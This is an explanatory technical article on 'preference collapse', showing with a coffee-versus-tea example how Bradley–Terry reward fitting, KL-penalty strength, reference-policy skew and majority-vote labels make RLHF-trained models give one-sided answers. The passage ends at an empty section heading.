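# Preference collapse: how one reward score fitted to divided preferences yields one-sided language model output

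## How comparisons between answers become a reward and then a model's behaviour

Preference collapse occurs when a language model almost always gives the same response to a prompt, even though people prefer different responses. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and traced it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In RLHF, people compare answers, a statistical model fitted to their comparisons gives each answer a single numerical score (the reward), and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Whether RLHF has to produce one-sided output when preferences are divided depends on the details of each step.

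Given a prompt, a language model draws the next token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, appends it, and repeats until the response is complete. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model's policy is its probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x.

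Developers build a policy in stages. Pretraining on a very large amount of text teaches the model to continue text, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers teaches it to respond to requests. RLHF, which became famous through ChatGPT, comes next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) now describes it as one part of a longer post-training process, which also includes newer reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF is used for qualities that are hard to check or quantify, such as style and tone. Many teams get some or all of their comparisons from other AI models instead of people, but the mathematics is the same.

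### Collecting comparisons

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the supervised stage and then ranked the models' outputs on some 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Each ranking implied a preference within every pair of responses, so ranking four responses produced six comparisons and ranking nine produced 36.

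Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026). But a verdict carries little information. The winning answer is only the better of those shown, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. Some early projects asked labelers to rate how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, then kept only the direction of the preference for training the reward. A 60–40 split in such data therefore shows how many verdicts went each way, but not how strongly the labelers felt.

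In the InstructGPT project, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If labelers judged independently and split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, that rate would correspond to a split of roughly 84–16. A mixture of near-unanimous and evenly divided pairs could give the same average, so the figure does not show how many prompts are contested.

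Xiao and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the prompt "Please suggest a drink" and two responses, "I would suggest coffee" and "I would suggest tea". Suppose that 60% of people prefer the coffee answer and 40% prefer the tea answer, and that these are the only answers the model can give. A real model can phrase either suggestion in many ways, but two responses are enough to follow the arithmetic.

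### Fitting the reward

To get from verdicts to scores, RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from match results. It gives each competitor a positive strength and sets the chance of winning equal to that competitor's share of the two strengths. If coffee has strength 3 and tea strength 2, coffee wins 3/(3 + 2) = 60% of comparisons. The reward r is the natural logarithm of the strength, which turns the rule into

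P(A preferred to B | x) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. It maps any difference in reward to a probability between 0 and 1, and equal rewards to one half.

Nobody observes these rewards, so developers estimate them. They take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number for a prompt and a response, and adjust this reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For each comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l, the logistic loss is

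−ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

The loss is small when the winner's reward is far above the loser's and grows steadily when the order is wrong.

Take 100 verdicts on the drink prompt, 60 for coffee and 40 for tea, and write Δ for the reward gap r(coffee) − r(tea). The average loss is −0.6 ln σ(Δ) − 0.4 ln σ(−Δ). Its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − 0.6, which vanishes exactly when the predicted chance of a coffee win is 0.6. Solving for the gap gives

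Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

This is the log-odds of the preference split. The average loss is 0.693 at a gap of zero and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at a gap of 0.405. Raising the gap to 2 increases the loss to 0.927, because the 40 verdicts for tea then add much more to it. The minority's verdicts therefore affect the fit by limiting the gap. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise describes training in general as moving the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data. A 51–49 split would give a gap of 0.04, and a 90–10 split a gap of 2.20.

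The verdicts determine only the gap between the two rewards and their scale. Rewards of 0.405 for coffee and 0 for tea fit the verdicts exactly as well as 10.405 and 10, because the formula uses only the difference. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by convention, shifting all rewards so that the contractors' example answers scored zero on average. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot establish that a good answer to one question deserves a higher score than a good answer to another. They do fix the scale of the rewards, because doubling both rewards would double the gap and raise the predicted share for coffee from 60% to 69%.

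The value 0.405 requires many verdicts on the same pair and a reward model flexible enough to match them. But Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) observe in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a given response typically appears in just one comparison, so a reward model must infer the division over coffee and tea from single verdicts on many similar prompts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects also discard the division before fitting, by reducing several people's labels to the majority's choice. On the drink prompt, this would record only a win for coffee. The loss would then keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would minimize it.

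The Bradley–Terry formula also doesn't show where the 40% comes from. Sun and colleagues derive the formula from a population of annotators who each have a fixed opinion, so the only randomness is in who gets the question. They note that it can equally be derived from randomness in the comparison itself. The reward difference is 0.405 whether sixty people in a hundred drink coffee and hate tea or one person picks coffee six times in ten.

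With more than two responses, the usual extension is the Plackett–Luce model. Its simplest form gives the probability that someone picks y out of all the available responses:

P(y | x) = e^r(x,y) / Σ e^r(x,y′),

where the sum runs over every response y′. Add water to the menu with strength 1, and the model predicts that 50% choose coffee, 33% tea and 17% water. Coffee still beats tea by three to two. To get the probability of a complete ranking, one applies the formula repeatedly, removing each winner: coffee first (3/6), then tea out of what remains (2/3), which makes the order coffee, tea, water one third likely. With two responses the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, and some reward gap then fits any split short of unanimity. With three or more, people's choices may not obey the model at all, and the meaning of the fitted reward becomes less clear.

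### Training the policy on the reward

In the last stage, the language model generates responses to new prompts, and the reward model scores them without further human labelling. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the language model's parameters towards higher scores.

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgement, and Liu and colleagues warn that a policy free to chase its scores can drift into exploiting its errors. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref, which is the model as it stood before reward training. For a given prompt x, training then aims to maximize

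E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

averaged over prompts. The term E[r(x,y)] is the mean reward of responses drawn from the policy π, and β, the KL coefficient, is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse, so that a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

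KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)],

with the sum over all responses y. In words: draw a response from the new policy, work out how many times more probable it has become than under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference policy suggests coffee and tea equally often. A policy that suggests coffee 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.020, and one that does so 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.368. With tea's reward set to 0 and β to 0.1, the 60% policy scores 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 0.020 = 0.241 on the whole objective.

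The divergence is not symmetric, so it is not a true distance. It is averaged over the new policy's own responses, so the penalty is severe for generating responses that the reference policy would hardly ever generate, and infinite for generating any to which the reference policy gives zero probability. The penalty for dropping a response that the reference policy did give is smaller. Dropping tea entirely from an even split adds a penalty of ln 2, or 0.693, before multiplication by β.

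Lambert finds some version of this penalty in most RLHF implementations as of 2026. Ouyang and colleagues applied it at each token to keep the policy from over-optimizing against the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues give another purpose that is more relevant to preference collapse, which is to preserve variety in the model's output and prevent it from settling on single high-reward answers.

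Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model. DPO uses a formula for the exact optimum of this objective to write the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy to the comparisons with the same logistic loss. Under ideal conditions, it reaches the same optimum as the longer procedure.

### Three different probabilities

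The 60% figure can refer to people, the reward model or the policy, and confusing the three quickly leads to mistakes in discussions of preference collapse.

Halpern and colleagues define the preference split as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to another on a given prompt. It describes people's preferences and does not depend on any language model. In the coffee and tea example, the split is 60% by assumption.

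The reward model's prediction, σ(r(coffee) − r(tea)), estimates that split. It would equal 60% after an ideal fit, but may not after a real one. Accuracy figures are a poor guide to how good the estimate is. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of their labelers and tested them on others, the models picked the preferred response 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. Accuracy can be low even when the estimate is right, because people disagree. On the drink prompt, a reward model with exactly the right gap could name the winner in only 60% of cases.

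The policy's probability, π(coffee | x), is how often the language model suggests coffee. Before reward training, it depends on pretraining and the example answers. It could be 50% or 95%, and it need not match what people like to drink. This probability is different from the reward model's prediction, though the two are easy to confuse because the Plackett–Luce formula also yields a distribution over responses that adds up to one. The training objective uses only the rewards, the reference policy and β, so no term in it compares π(coffee | x) with 0.6.

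## Why maximizing the fitted reward turns a 60–40 split into one answer

Suppose RLHF works perfectly up to its last stage. Sixty per cent of people prefer the coffee answer, and the reward model has learned this exactly, with a reward gap of 0.405. Suppose also that training has no KL penalty, so the only objective is to maximize the mean reward. The best policy then suggests coffee every time.

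To see why, set tea's reward to 0 and write p for the probability that the model suggests coffee. The mean reward is

0.405 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 0.405p.

The mean reward increases linearly with p, so each extra percentage point of coffee adds the same amount, whether the model currently suggests coffee 10% of the time or 90%. A policy that matches the preference split scores 0.243, and one that never mentions tea scores 0.405. The logistic loss is lowest at a predicted share of 60%, but the mean reward has no turning point, so the best value of p is 1.

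The best policy is the same whatever the size of the majority. Xiao and colleagues use the example of a 51–49 split, where the reward gap is only 0.040. The line is then a tenth as steep as for the 60–40 split, but it still slopes upwards, and the best policy still gives the majority's answer every time. A 90–10 split leads to the same policy, so nobody could tell from the model's output which of these splits it was trained on.

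### The proof and what it assumes

The general result is Proposition 3.1 of the same paper. Fix a prompt x and let y* be a response with the highest reward. For any policy π,

Σ π(y | x) r(x,y) ≤ Σ π(y | x) r(x,y*) = r(x,y*).

The inequality holds because replacing every reward with the highest one cannot lower the sum, and the equality holds because the probabilities add up to one. A policy reaches the upper limit only if it gives no probability to any response with a lower reward. Xiao and colleagues call the result almost trivial, since a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest value. If two responses tie for the highest reward, any split of probability between them is equally good.

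The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that the optimizer finds the exact maximum. The top response does not have to be the first choice of a majority. On the menu of coffee, tea and water, the best policy always suggests coffee, although half of the people would choose something else. With ten drinks, one of strength 1.1 and nine of strength 1, the policy would still always suggest the strongest, although it would be the first choice of only 11% of people.

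The proof also doesn't need the reward gap to be accurate, because it uses only the order of the rewards. A gap of 0.1 or 3 would give the same policy as 0.405. Assuming that the reward reproduces the split shows that one-sided output can occur even when the reward model has no fault. But the sign of the gap matters a great deal, and it is likely to be wrong when opinion is nearly even. If 51% of people prefer coffee and a developer collects 100 independent verdicts, there is a 38% chance that most of them favour tea. A reward fitted to those verdicts would produce a model that always gives the less popular answer.

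Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had already described the effect for language models in general, calling it "distribution collapse". They attribute it to using reinforcement learning, which looks for the best action, to train a model that is supposed to produce a varied distribution of text. They accept that one might want only the best output in translation or summarization, but point out that a model's single most likely output is often poor. They also list studies, on tasks from translation to code generation, in which training on a reward made output less fluent and less diverse. The usual measures in this work, such as entropy and repetition frequency, cannot separate the effect of maximization from the effects of a flawed reward.

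### How training reaches one answer

The proof identifies the best policy without describing the path to it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the path for an idealized learner that follows the exact slope of the mean reward, with no sampling noise. Write p_i for the current probability of response i, and a_i for its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current mean reward. The logarithm of the ratio p_i/p_j then changes at the rate

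p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

For coffee and tea this comes to 2p(1 − p) × 0.405, which is positive whenever the model still gives both answers, so coffee's odds keep rising. With a 51–49 split, the gap is 0.040 instead of 0.405, and coffee needs about ten times as long to reach any given probability. A run that stops early can therefore leave a model that still gives both answers, especially when opinion is close to even. But the mixture would depend on the starting point and the length of the run, and would match the preference split only by chance.

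In the formula, each response's probability multiplies its advantage, so common responses get a larger push. This can produce one-sided output that the proof doesn't predict. Suppose the model starts by suggesting coffee 5% of the time, tea 60% and water 35%, with rewards that match their strengths of 3, 2 and 1. Tea gains on coffee at first, even though coffee has the higher reward. If training ended with tea in the lead, optimization would have failed, because the policy that maximizes the objective suggests only coffee.

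Ties can also break during training. Sinha and colleagues tested a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization, on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. The learned policy put most of its probability on one region, although the proof allows any division among the four. The formula explains this result, because the more common of two equally good outcomes gains probability faster as long as worse outcomes remain. The argument does depend on unequal rewards, though Sinha and colleagues write that it does not. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the formula predicts no change in the policy.

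More exploration would not change the optimum. Korbak and colleagues consider a learner that samples uniformly from all possible texts and so never misses an answer. Its best policy would still assign all probability to the highest-scoring answer.

### What a KL penalty prevents

RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which prevents full collapse because it rises more and more steeply as one answer nears certainty. Suppose the reference policy suggests coffee and tea equally often. Dropping tea entirely adds a penalty of only 0.693β, which a large enough reward gap would outweigh, but the penalty's slope at a coffee probability of p is β ln[p/(1 − p)], which grows without limit as p approaches 1. With β = 0.1 and p = 0.999, the slope is 0.69, while the mean reward rises with p at a rate of only 0.405. Shifting some probability back to tea would therefore improve the overall objective.

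The same holds for any number of responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that score steps of reasoning, includes a proof that the penalized objective has a single best policy, which gives every option some probability as long as the reference policy does. Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as independent of regularization, but their theorem covers only the mean reward without regularization. They later treat the KL penalty as something that counters collapse and needs careful tuning.

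So with any fixed penalty weight and a finite reward gap, the optimal model will still sometimes suggest tea. The frequency depends on β and the reference policy, and may be too low for a user ever to notice.

### Single labels and majority votes

The argument assumes that the reward model reproduces the 60–40 split. But most pairs are judged only once, so a reward model that memorized every verdict, instead of averaging over similar prompts, would predict each one with near certainty.

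Where several people label the same pair, merging their verdicts by majority vote exaggerates the split. Suppose three people, drawn independently from a population that favours coffee 60–40, vote on each pair. Coffee wins the vote if all three choose it or exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

The merged labels therefore favour coffee 64.8% of the time, and a reward model that fits them perfectly learns a larger gap than people's preferences justify. The distortion grows with the number of annotators:

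| Annotators per pair | Merged labels favouring coffee | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 0.77 |
| 25 | 84.6% | 1.70 |
| 101 | 97.9% | 3.8 |

As the number of annotators increases, the merged share tends to 100% and the reward gap grows without bound. Adding annotators therefore removes the division of opinion from the data, whereas asking more people normally gives a better estimate of it. A narrower majority grows more slowly. A 51–49 split becomes 51.5% with three annotators and about 58% with 101.

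Merging changes the optimal policy only when there is a KL penalty, because the policy then depends on the reward gap relative to the KL coefficient β. Without a penalty, the optimal policy already always answers coffee. Going from one annotator to 101 multiplies the gap by about nine, which has the same effect as dividing β by nine. If the gap grows large enough, any fixed β is too small to preserve the minority's answer.

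Few projects collect close to 101 verdicts per pair, but merging has a visible effect with far fewer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. After they set aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues had restored the high-disagreement samples left out of the public version of HelpSteer2, an omission that also removes splits before training.

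They then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, once with merged labels and once with every verdict as a separate example, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the model trained on merged labels gave the response it preferred an average win probability of 79%, against 67% for the model trained on separate verdicts. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Some of the excess over 50% comes from the measure itself, because it always uses the response the model prefers, so even random errors raise the average. But merging clearly made the predictions more decisive.

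Zhang and colleagues found that reward models produced similar reward gaps on pairs where annotators disagreed and on pairs with high agreement, even when trained on the separate verdicts. The models had apparently learned which response tends to win but not how contested the choice was. With such a reward, the policy would be more one-sided at any given KL coefficient than the 0.405 calculation implies.

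*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless recommends merging when several annotators label each pair, because it guarantees that a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative, gets the highest reward. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting can fail to put such a response first. Merging thus makes the reward a more reliable guide to which response should win, but discards information about how narrowly it won.

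### Related failures and the name "preference collapse"

The one-sided coffee answer has a high score because most people prefer it. This can look like reward hacking, but in reward hacking a policy finds responses that score highly although people do not like them. A better reward model would reduce reward hacking, but Korbak and colleagues note that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would still lead to a single output under pure maximization.

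"Reward collapse" is a fault in the reward model. Late in training on rankings, the model can give responses the same spread of scores for every prompt. An open-ended request with many about equally good answers then gets the same pattern of rewards as a question with one right answer. Xiao and colleagues cite this as a reason to control how long the reward model trains. Reward collapse can distort the reward gap between coffee and tea, but the maximization effect occurs even when the gap is exactly right.

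The term "preference collapse" has more than one meaning. In the main text of their 2024 paper, Xiao and colleagues use it only for an extreme bias inherited from the reference policy. If the reference policy never suggests tea, the KL penalty keeps tea's probability at zero no matter how much people like it. Xiao and colleagues call the effect of pure reward maximization "modal collapse". In an appendix, they also use "preference collapse" for the near-total dominance of one answer that a small KL coefficient can produce.

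We use "preference collapse" here in a wider sense, to mean that a model gives almost always the same response although people's preferences are divided, whatever the cause. We still need to identify the cause, because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. For example, raising the KL coefficient makes the model favour the highest-reward response less strongly, but it also gives a skewed reference policy more influence.

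## How the KL coefficient and the reference model set the final split

With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps some probability on both coffee and tea. An exact formula gives the split in terms of the reward gap, the KL coefficient β and how often the reference policy suggests each drink.

### The optimal policy

Take the objective for one prompt, which is the mean reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Dividing it by β does not change which policy is best, and writing r/β as ln exp(r/β) brings both terms under one logarithm:

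E[ln(π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / π(y | x))].

The top of this fraction is not a probability distribution, because its values do not add up to one. Call their sum over all responses Z(x), and divide by it to get a distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then equals ln Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this formula. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude from it that training with a KL penalty moves the policy towards a fixed target distribution, so if that target is one-sided, a better optimizer will only reach one-sided output more reliably.

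Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which makes it impractical to compute, but it cancels when we compare two responses:

π*(coffee)/π*(tea) = [π_ref(coffee)/π_ref(tea)] × exp(Δ/β).

The reward gap Δ is ln 1.5 in the running example, so

final odds = reference odds × 1.5^(1/β).

### An even reference policy

If the reference policy suggests coffee and tea equally often, the reference odds are 1, so only the second factor affects the split. The table gives the share of coffee in the optimal policy for the 60–40 split and for a narrower and a wider majority.

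| β | 51–49 split | 60–40 split | 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.5% | 55.1% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 52.0% | 69.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 88.4% | 99.998% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 69.0% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the split. Smaller values exaggerate the majority, and larger ones make the model more evenly divided than people are. A KL penalty therefore does not always make output more concentrated than human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also makes this point, and says the outcome depends on the reward, the reference and the human distribution used for comparison.

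Unlike under pure maximization, the size of the majority affects the final split. At β = 0.1, a 51–49 split becomes roughly 60–40, and a 60–40 split becomes nearly unanimous. Xiao and colleagues note that at this β, a majority above 70% gives the leading answer more than 99% of the probability. By the formula, a majority of 61.3% is enough.

Small values of β have such a large effect because the ratio of two responses' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a reward gap of 0.1, which under Bradley–Terry corresponds to a split of only 52.5–47.5. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the favoured response becomes e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely as the other.

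### A skewed reference policy

Suppose the reference policy suggests coffee only 20% of the time, so the reference odds are 0.25. At β = 1 the final odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so the trained model suggests coffee 27.3% of the time, although 60% of people prefer it. For the model to reach 60%, the factor 1.5^(1/β) has to equal 6, which requires a β of about 0.23.

If the reference policy suggests coffee 80% of the time, no β brings that share down to 60%. The reward favours coffee, so training with any positive β raises the share, only slightly if β is very large and more if it is smaller.

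| Reference policy's share of coffee | Optimal share at β = 1 | Optimal share at β = 0.1 | β that gives 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
| 20% | 27.3% | 93.5% | 0.23 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% | 1 |
| 55% | 64.7% | 98.6% | 1.98 |
| 80% | 85.7% | 99.6% | none |

If L is the logarithm of the reference odds, the β that reproduces the preference split is Δ/(Δ − L), provided that L is smaller than Δ. The right β therefore depends on the reference policy and, unless the reference is even, on the split. With the reference at 20% coffee, β must be 0.028 to reproduce a 51–49 split and 0.61 to reproduce a 90–10 split. Developers normally choose one β for a whole training run, so they can match the splits on all prompts only if the reference policy happens to be skewed by the right amount on each of them. At β = 0.1, for example, the reference would have to suggest coffee 2.5% of the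 time for the trained model to match a 60–40 split in favor of coffee.

At β = 1, it would be enough for the reference policy to be uniform over all responses. Xiao and colleagues point out that no language model is like that, since a uniform distribution over texts would produce mostly gibberish. (An entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty has the same optimum as a uniform reference, which is the starting point for their own correction.)

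GX-Chen and colleagues tested a related prediction, that two responses become equally likely when the difference in reward equals β times the difference in reference log-probability. For coffee and tea with a 20% reference, this happens at β = 0.29. The researchers' simulation gave one response a reward of 1.0 and the other 0.75, but the reference policy made the higher-reward response about seven times less likely. By the formula, the two should be equally likely at a β of about 0.132, and the more likely response in the trained policies did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

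The reference policy's effect is clearest when people are divided 50–50. The reward gap is then zero, so the final odds equal the reference odds at every β, and a model that started at 80–20 would stay there. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that lowering β does not make the rarer of two equally good answers more likely relative to the other. They trained a small language model to give either 1 or 2 as a random number, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start.

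The formula explains why training did not correct the initial imbalance. But it doesn't explain why the other number disappeared, because the optimal policy would have kept the original odds. The tie-breaking that Sinha and colleagues found during training is a more likely cause. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called mode anchored reward augmentation, which changes the rewards to make good answers equally likely.

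#### How skewed are real reference policies?

Xiao and colleagues compared the reference policy with the reward model in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt in a dataset, they generated two responses and calculated the first one's share of the pair's combined probability under the reference policy. These shares were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the shares implied by the reward model for the same pairs were spread much more evenly in between. At β = 1, the optimal policy would therefore follow the reference policy on most of these pairs, regardless of which response the reward model scored higher.

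They tentatively attribute this to length, because a response's probability tends to shrink exponentially as the response gets longer. If a typical token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely.

This explanation also limits what we can conclude from the finding about divided opinion. The pairs were individual texts, but a model can recommend coffee in thousands of ways, and its overall probability of doing so is the sum of the probabilities of all those texts. Two individual texts can differ a thousandfold in probability even if the model recommends each drink half the time.

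The formula would apply directly to the two totals if all the coffee texts had one reward and all the tea texts another. But rewards also vary with wording, and a small β increases the effect of those differences too. At β = 0.1, if a phrasing scores 0.2 above the others, its odds relative to them rise more than sevenfold. A model can therefore lose variety in both wording and opinion.

### Other penalties

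KL is one of many ways to measure how far a policy has moved. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to a wider family, the f-divergences, partly to keep output more diverse. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y | x) f(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u ln u gives the usual penalty, which this literature calls reverse KL. Choosing −ln u gives forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the new policy's. Choosing (u − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

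*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) derives the optimal policy for such penalties. With β as the weight of the penalty, it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) (f′)⁻¹((r(x,y) − λ(x))/β),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ(x) is the normalizing constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. For reverse KL, subtracting λ inside the function has the same effect as dividing by Z(x) outside it. This is not true of other divergences. Xiao and colleagues leave λ out of their version of the formula, so it is not correct in general.

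The paper's main conclusion, that switching to another f-divergence does not remove the reference policy's bias, still holds. Two responses with equal rewards get the same factor (f′)⁻¹, so if both keep nonzero probability, their odds stay the same as in the reference policy, whereas preference matching would make them equally likely. And because (f′)⁻¹ never decreases as the reward rises, training still cannot lower the share of coffee suggestions to 60% if the reference policy suggests coffee 80% of the time.

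The choice of divergence does affect how quickly output becomes one-sided as β falls. With an even reference and a 60–40 split, the optimal shares of coffee are:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 59.8% | 55.1% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 81.1% | 75.3% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 89.2% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 94.2% | 100% |

Under forward KL, tea's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β once β is small, instead of exponentially. Under the chi-squared penalty, tea's probability is already exactly zero at β = 0.1. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) includes a general condition under which an f-divergence can have this effect.

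These comparisons at equal β can mislead, because the same β sets a different penalty strength in each column. Reverse KL with a β of 0.19 would also give coffee 89.2%. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows more generally that forward KL has the same optimum as reverse KL with a transformed reward, −β ln(λ − r) plus a constant. For coffee and tea at β = 0.1, the transformation cuts the reward gap from 0.405 to 0.211.

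Researchers disagree about how much forward KL helps. Its reputation for covering many good answers comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a complicated one. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not apply to flexible language models trained on a reward, and that either form of KL can produce varied or one-sided output, depending on β, the rewards and the reference. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) presents alternative divergences as a neglected way to reduce diversity loss in training on checkable answers. The drink prompt is consistent with both positions, because forward KL preserves more of the minority answer than reverse KL at the same β but still leaves it only 1.2% at β = 0.01.

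GX-Chen and colleagues also show that forward KL can give some probability to a response with zero reference probability if its reward is high enough. This is an exception to the claim by Xiao and colleagues that such a response stays at zero under any f-divergence. If the reference policy always suggested tea, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would suggest coffee 75% of the time. However, training would first have to find the coffee answer, which a model that never gives it cannot do by sampling from itself.

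### Stopping early

These figures all describe the end point of training, and developers often stop before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues say that, judging from public information, OpenAI appears to use early stopping among other methods. They accept that stopping early reduces the bias but say it can't eliminate it, because the training target is still biased.

We can check this with the idealized equation from Sinha and colleagues, in which coffee's log-odds grow at a rate of 2p(1 − p)Δ without a penalty. Suppose training starts from an even reference policy and stops when coffee's probability reaches 60% on the prompt with a 60–40 split. Coffee's probability is then 51.0% on a prompt with a 51–49 split and 84.9% on one with a 90–10 split. Early stopping matches the splits surprisingly well because the log-odds at first grow in proportion to the reward gap.

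Early stopping does much worse if the reference policy is skewed. With the same 60–40 split and the same stopping time, a reference share of 20% rises only to 25%, and a share of 80% rises to 84%. More training would eventually take the first share up to and past 60%, but it would move the second further from 60%. The calculation also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one can change the answers to another.

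### What a published coefficient means

The optimal policy depends on the rewards and β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying all rewards and β by ten leaves it unchanged. A published β is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know the scale of the rewards. The tables above use a log-odds scale, on which a reward gap of 0.405 corresponds to a 60–40 split in preferences.

DPO uses this scale automatically. Its loss takes the change in the log-odds of two responses relative to the reference policy, multiplies it by β, and fits the result to people's verdicts. On the drink prompt, an ideal fit makes β times the change equal to 0.405. Rafailov and colleagues used a default β of 0.1, and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts. If the reference policy chose each drink equally often, these values would lead to 98.3% and 69.2% coffee. Both figures are for a perfect fit to many verdicts on the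 same pair, and actual training stops well short of that.

The scale is harder to determine with a separate reward model. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives a β of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Meta first "whitened" the reward scores, shifting and rescaling them to a standard spread, partly to balance them against the penalty. If the scores were on a log-odds scale instead, a β of 0.01 would give coffee odds of 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17 to one.

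If the original scores had a standard deviation of 3, a β of 0.01 would act like 0.03 on the original scale, and coffee's odds would still be more than 700,000 to one. For it to act like a β of 1, the standard deviation would have to be 100, which is implausible for log-odds. So the optimal policy was probably very one-sided on prompts where the reward model gave the responses clearly different scores. The released models may not have come close to that policy, since Meta trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

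If an overconfident reward model's reward gaps are twice as large as people's preferences justify, β = 2 would restore the 60–40 split from an even reference. Xiao and colleagues suggest that β can calibrate a poorly fitted reward, but a single β can only correct the gaps if they are all exaggerated by the same factor. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more severe failure, in which models repeated high-reward tokens when an overconfident reward model made the KL penalty ineffective.

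#### Why developers choose small values

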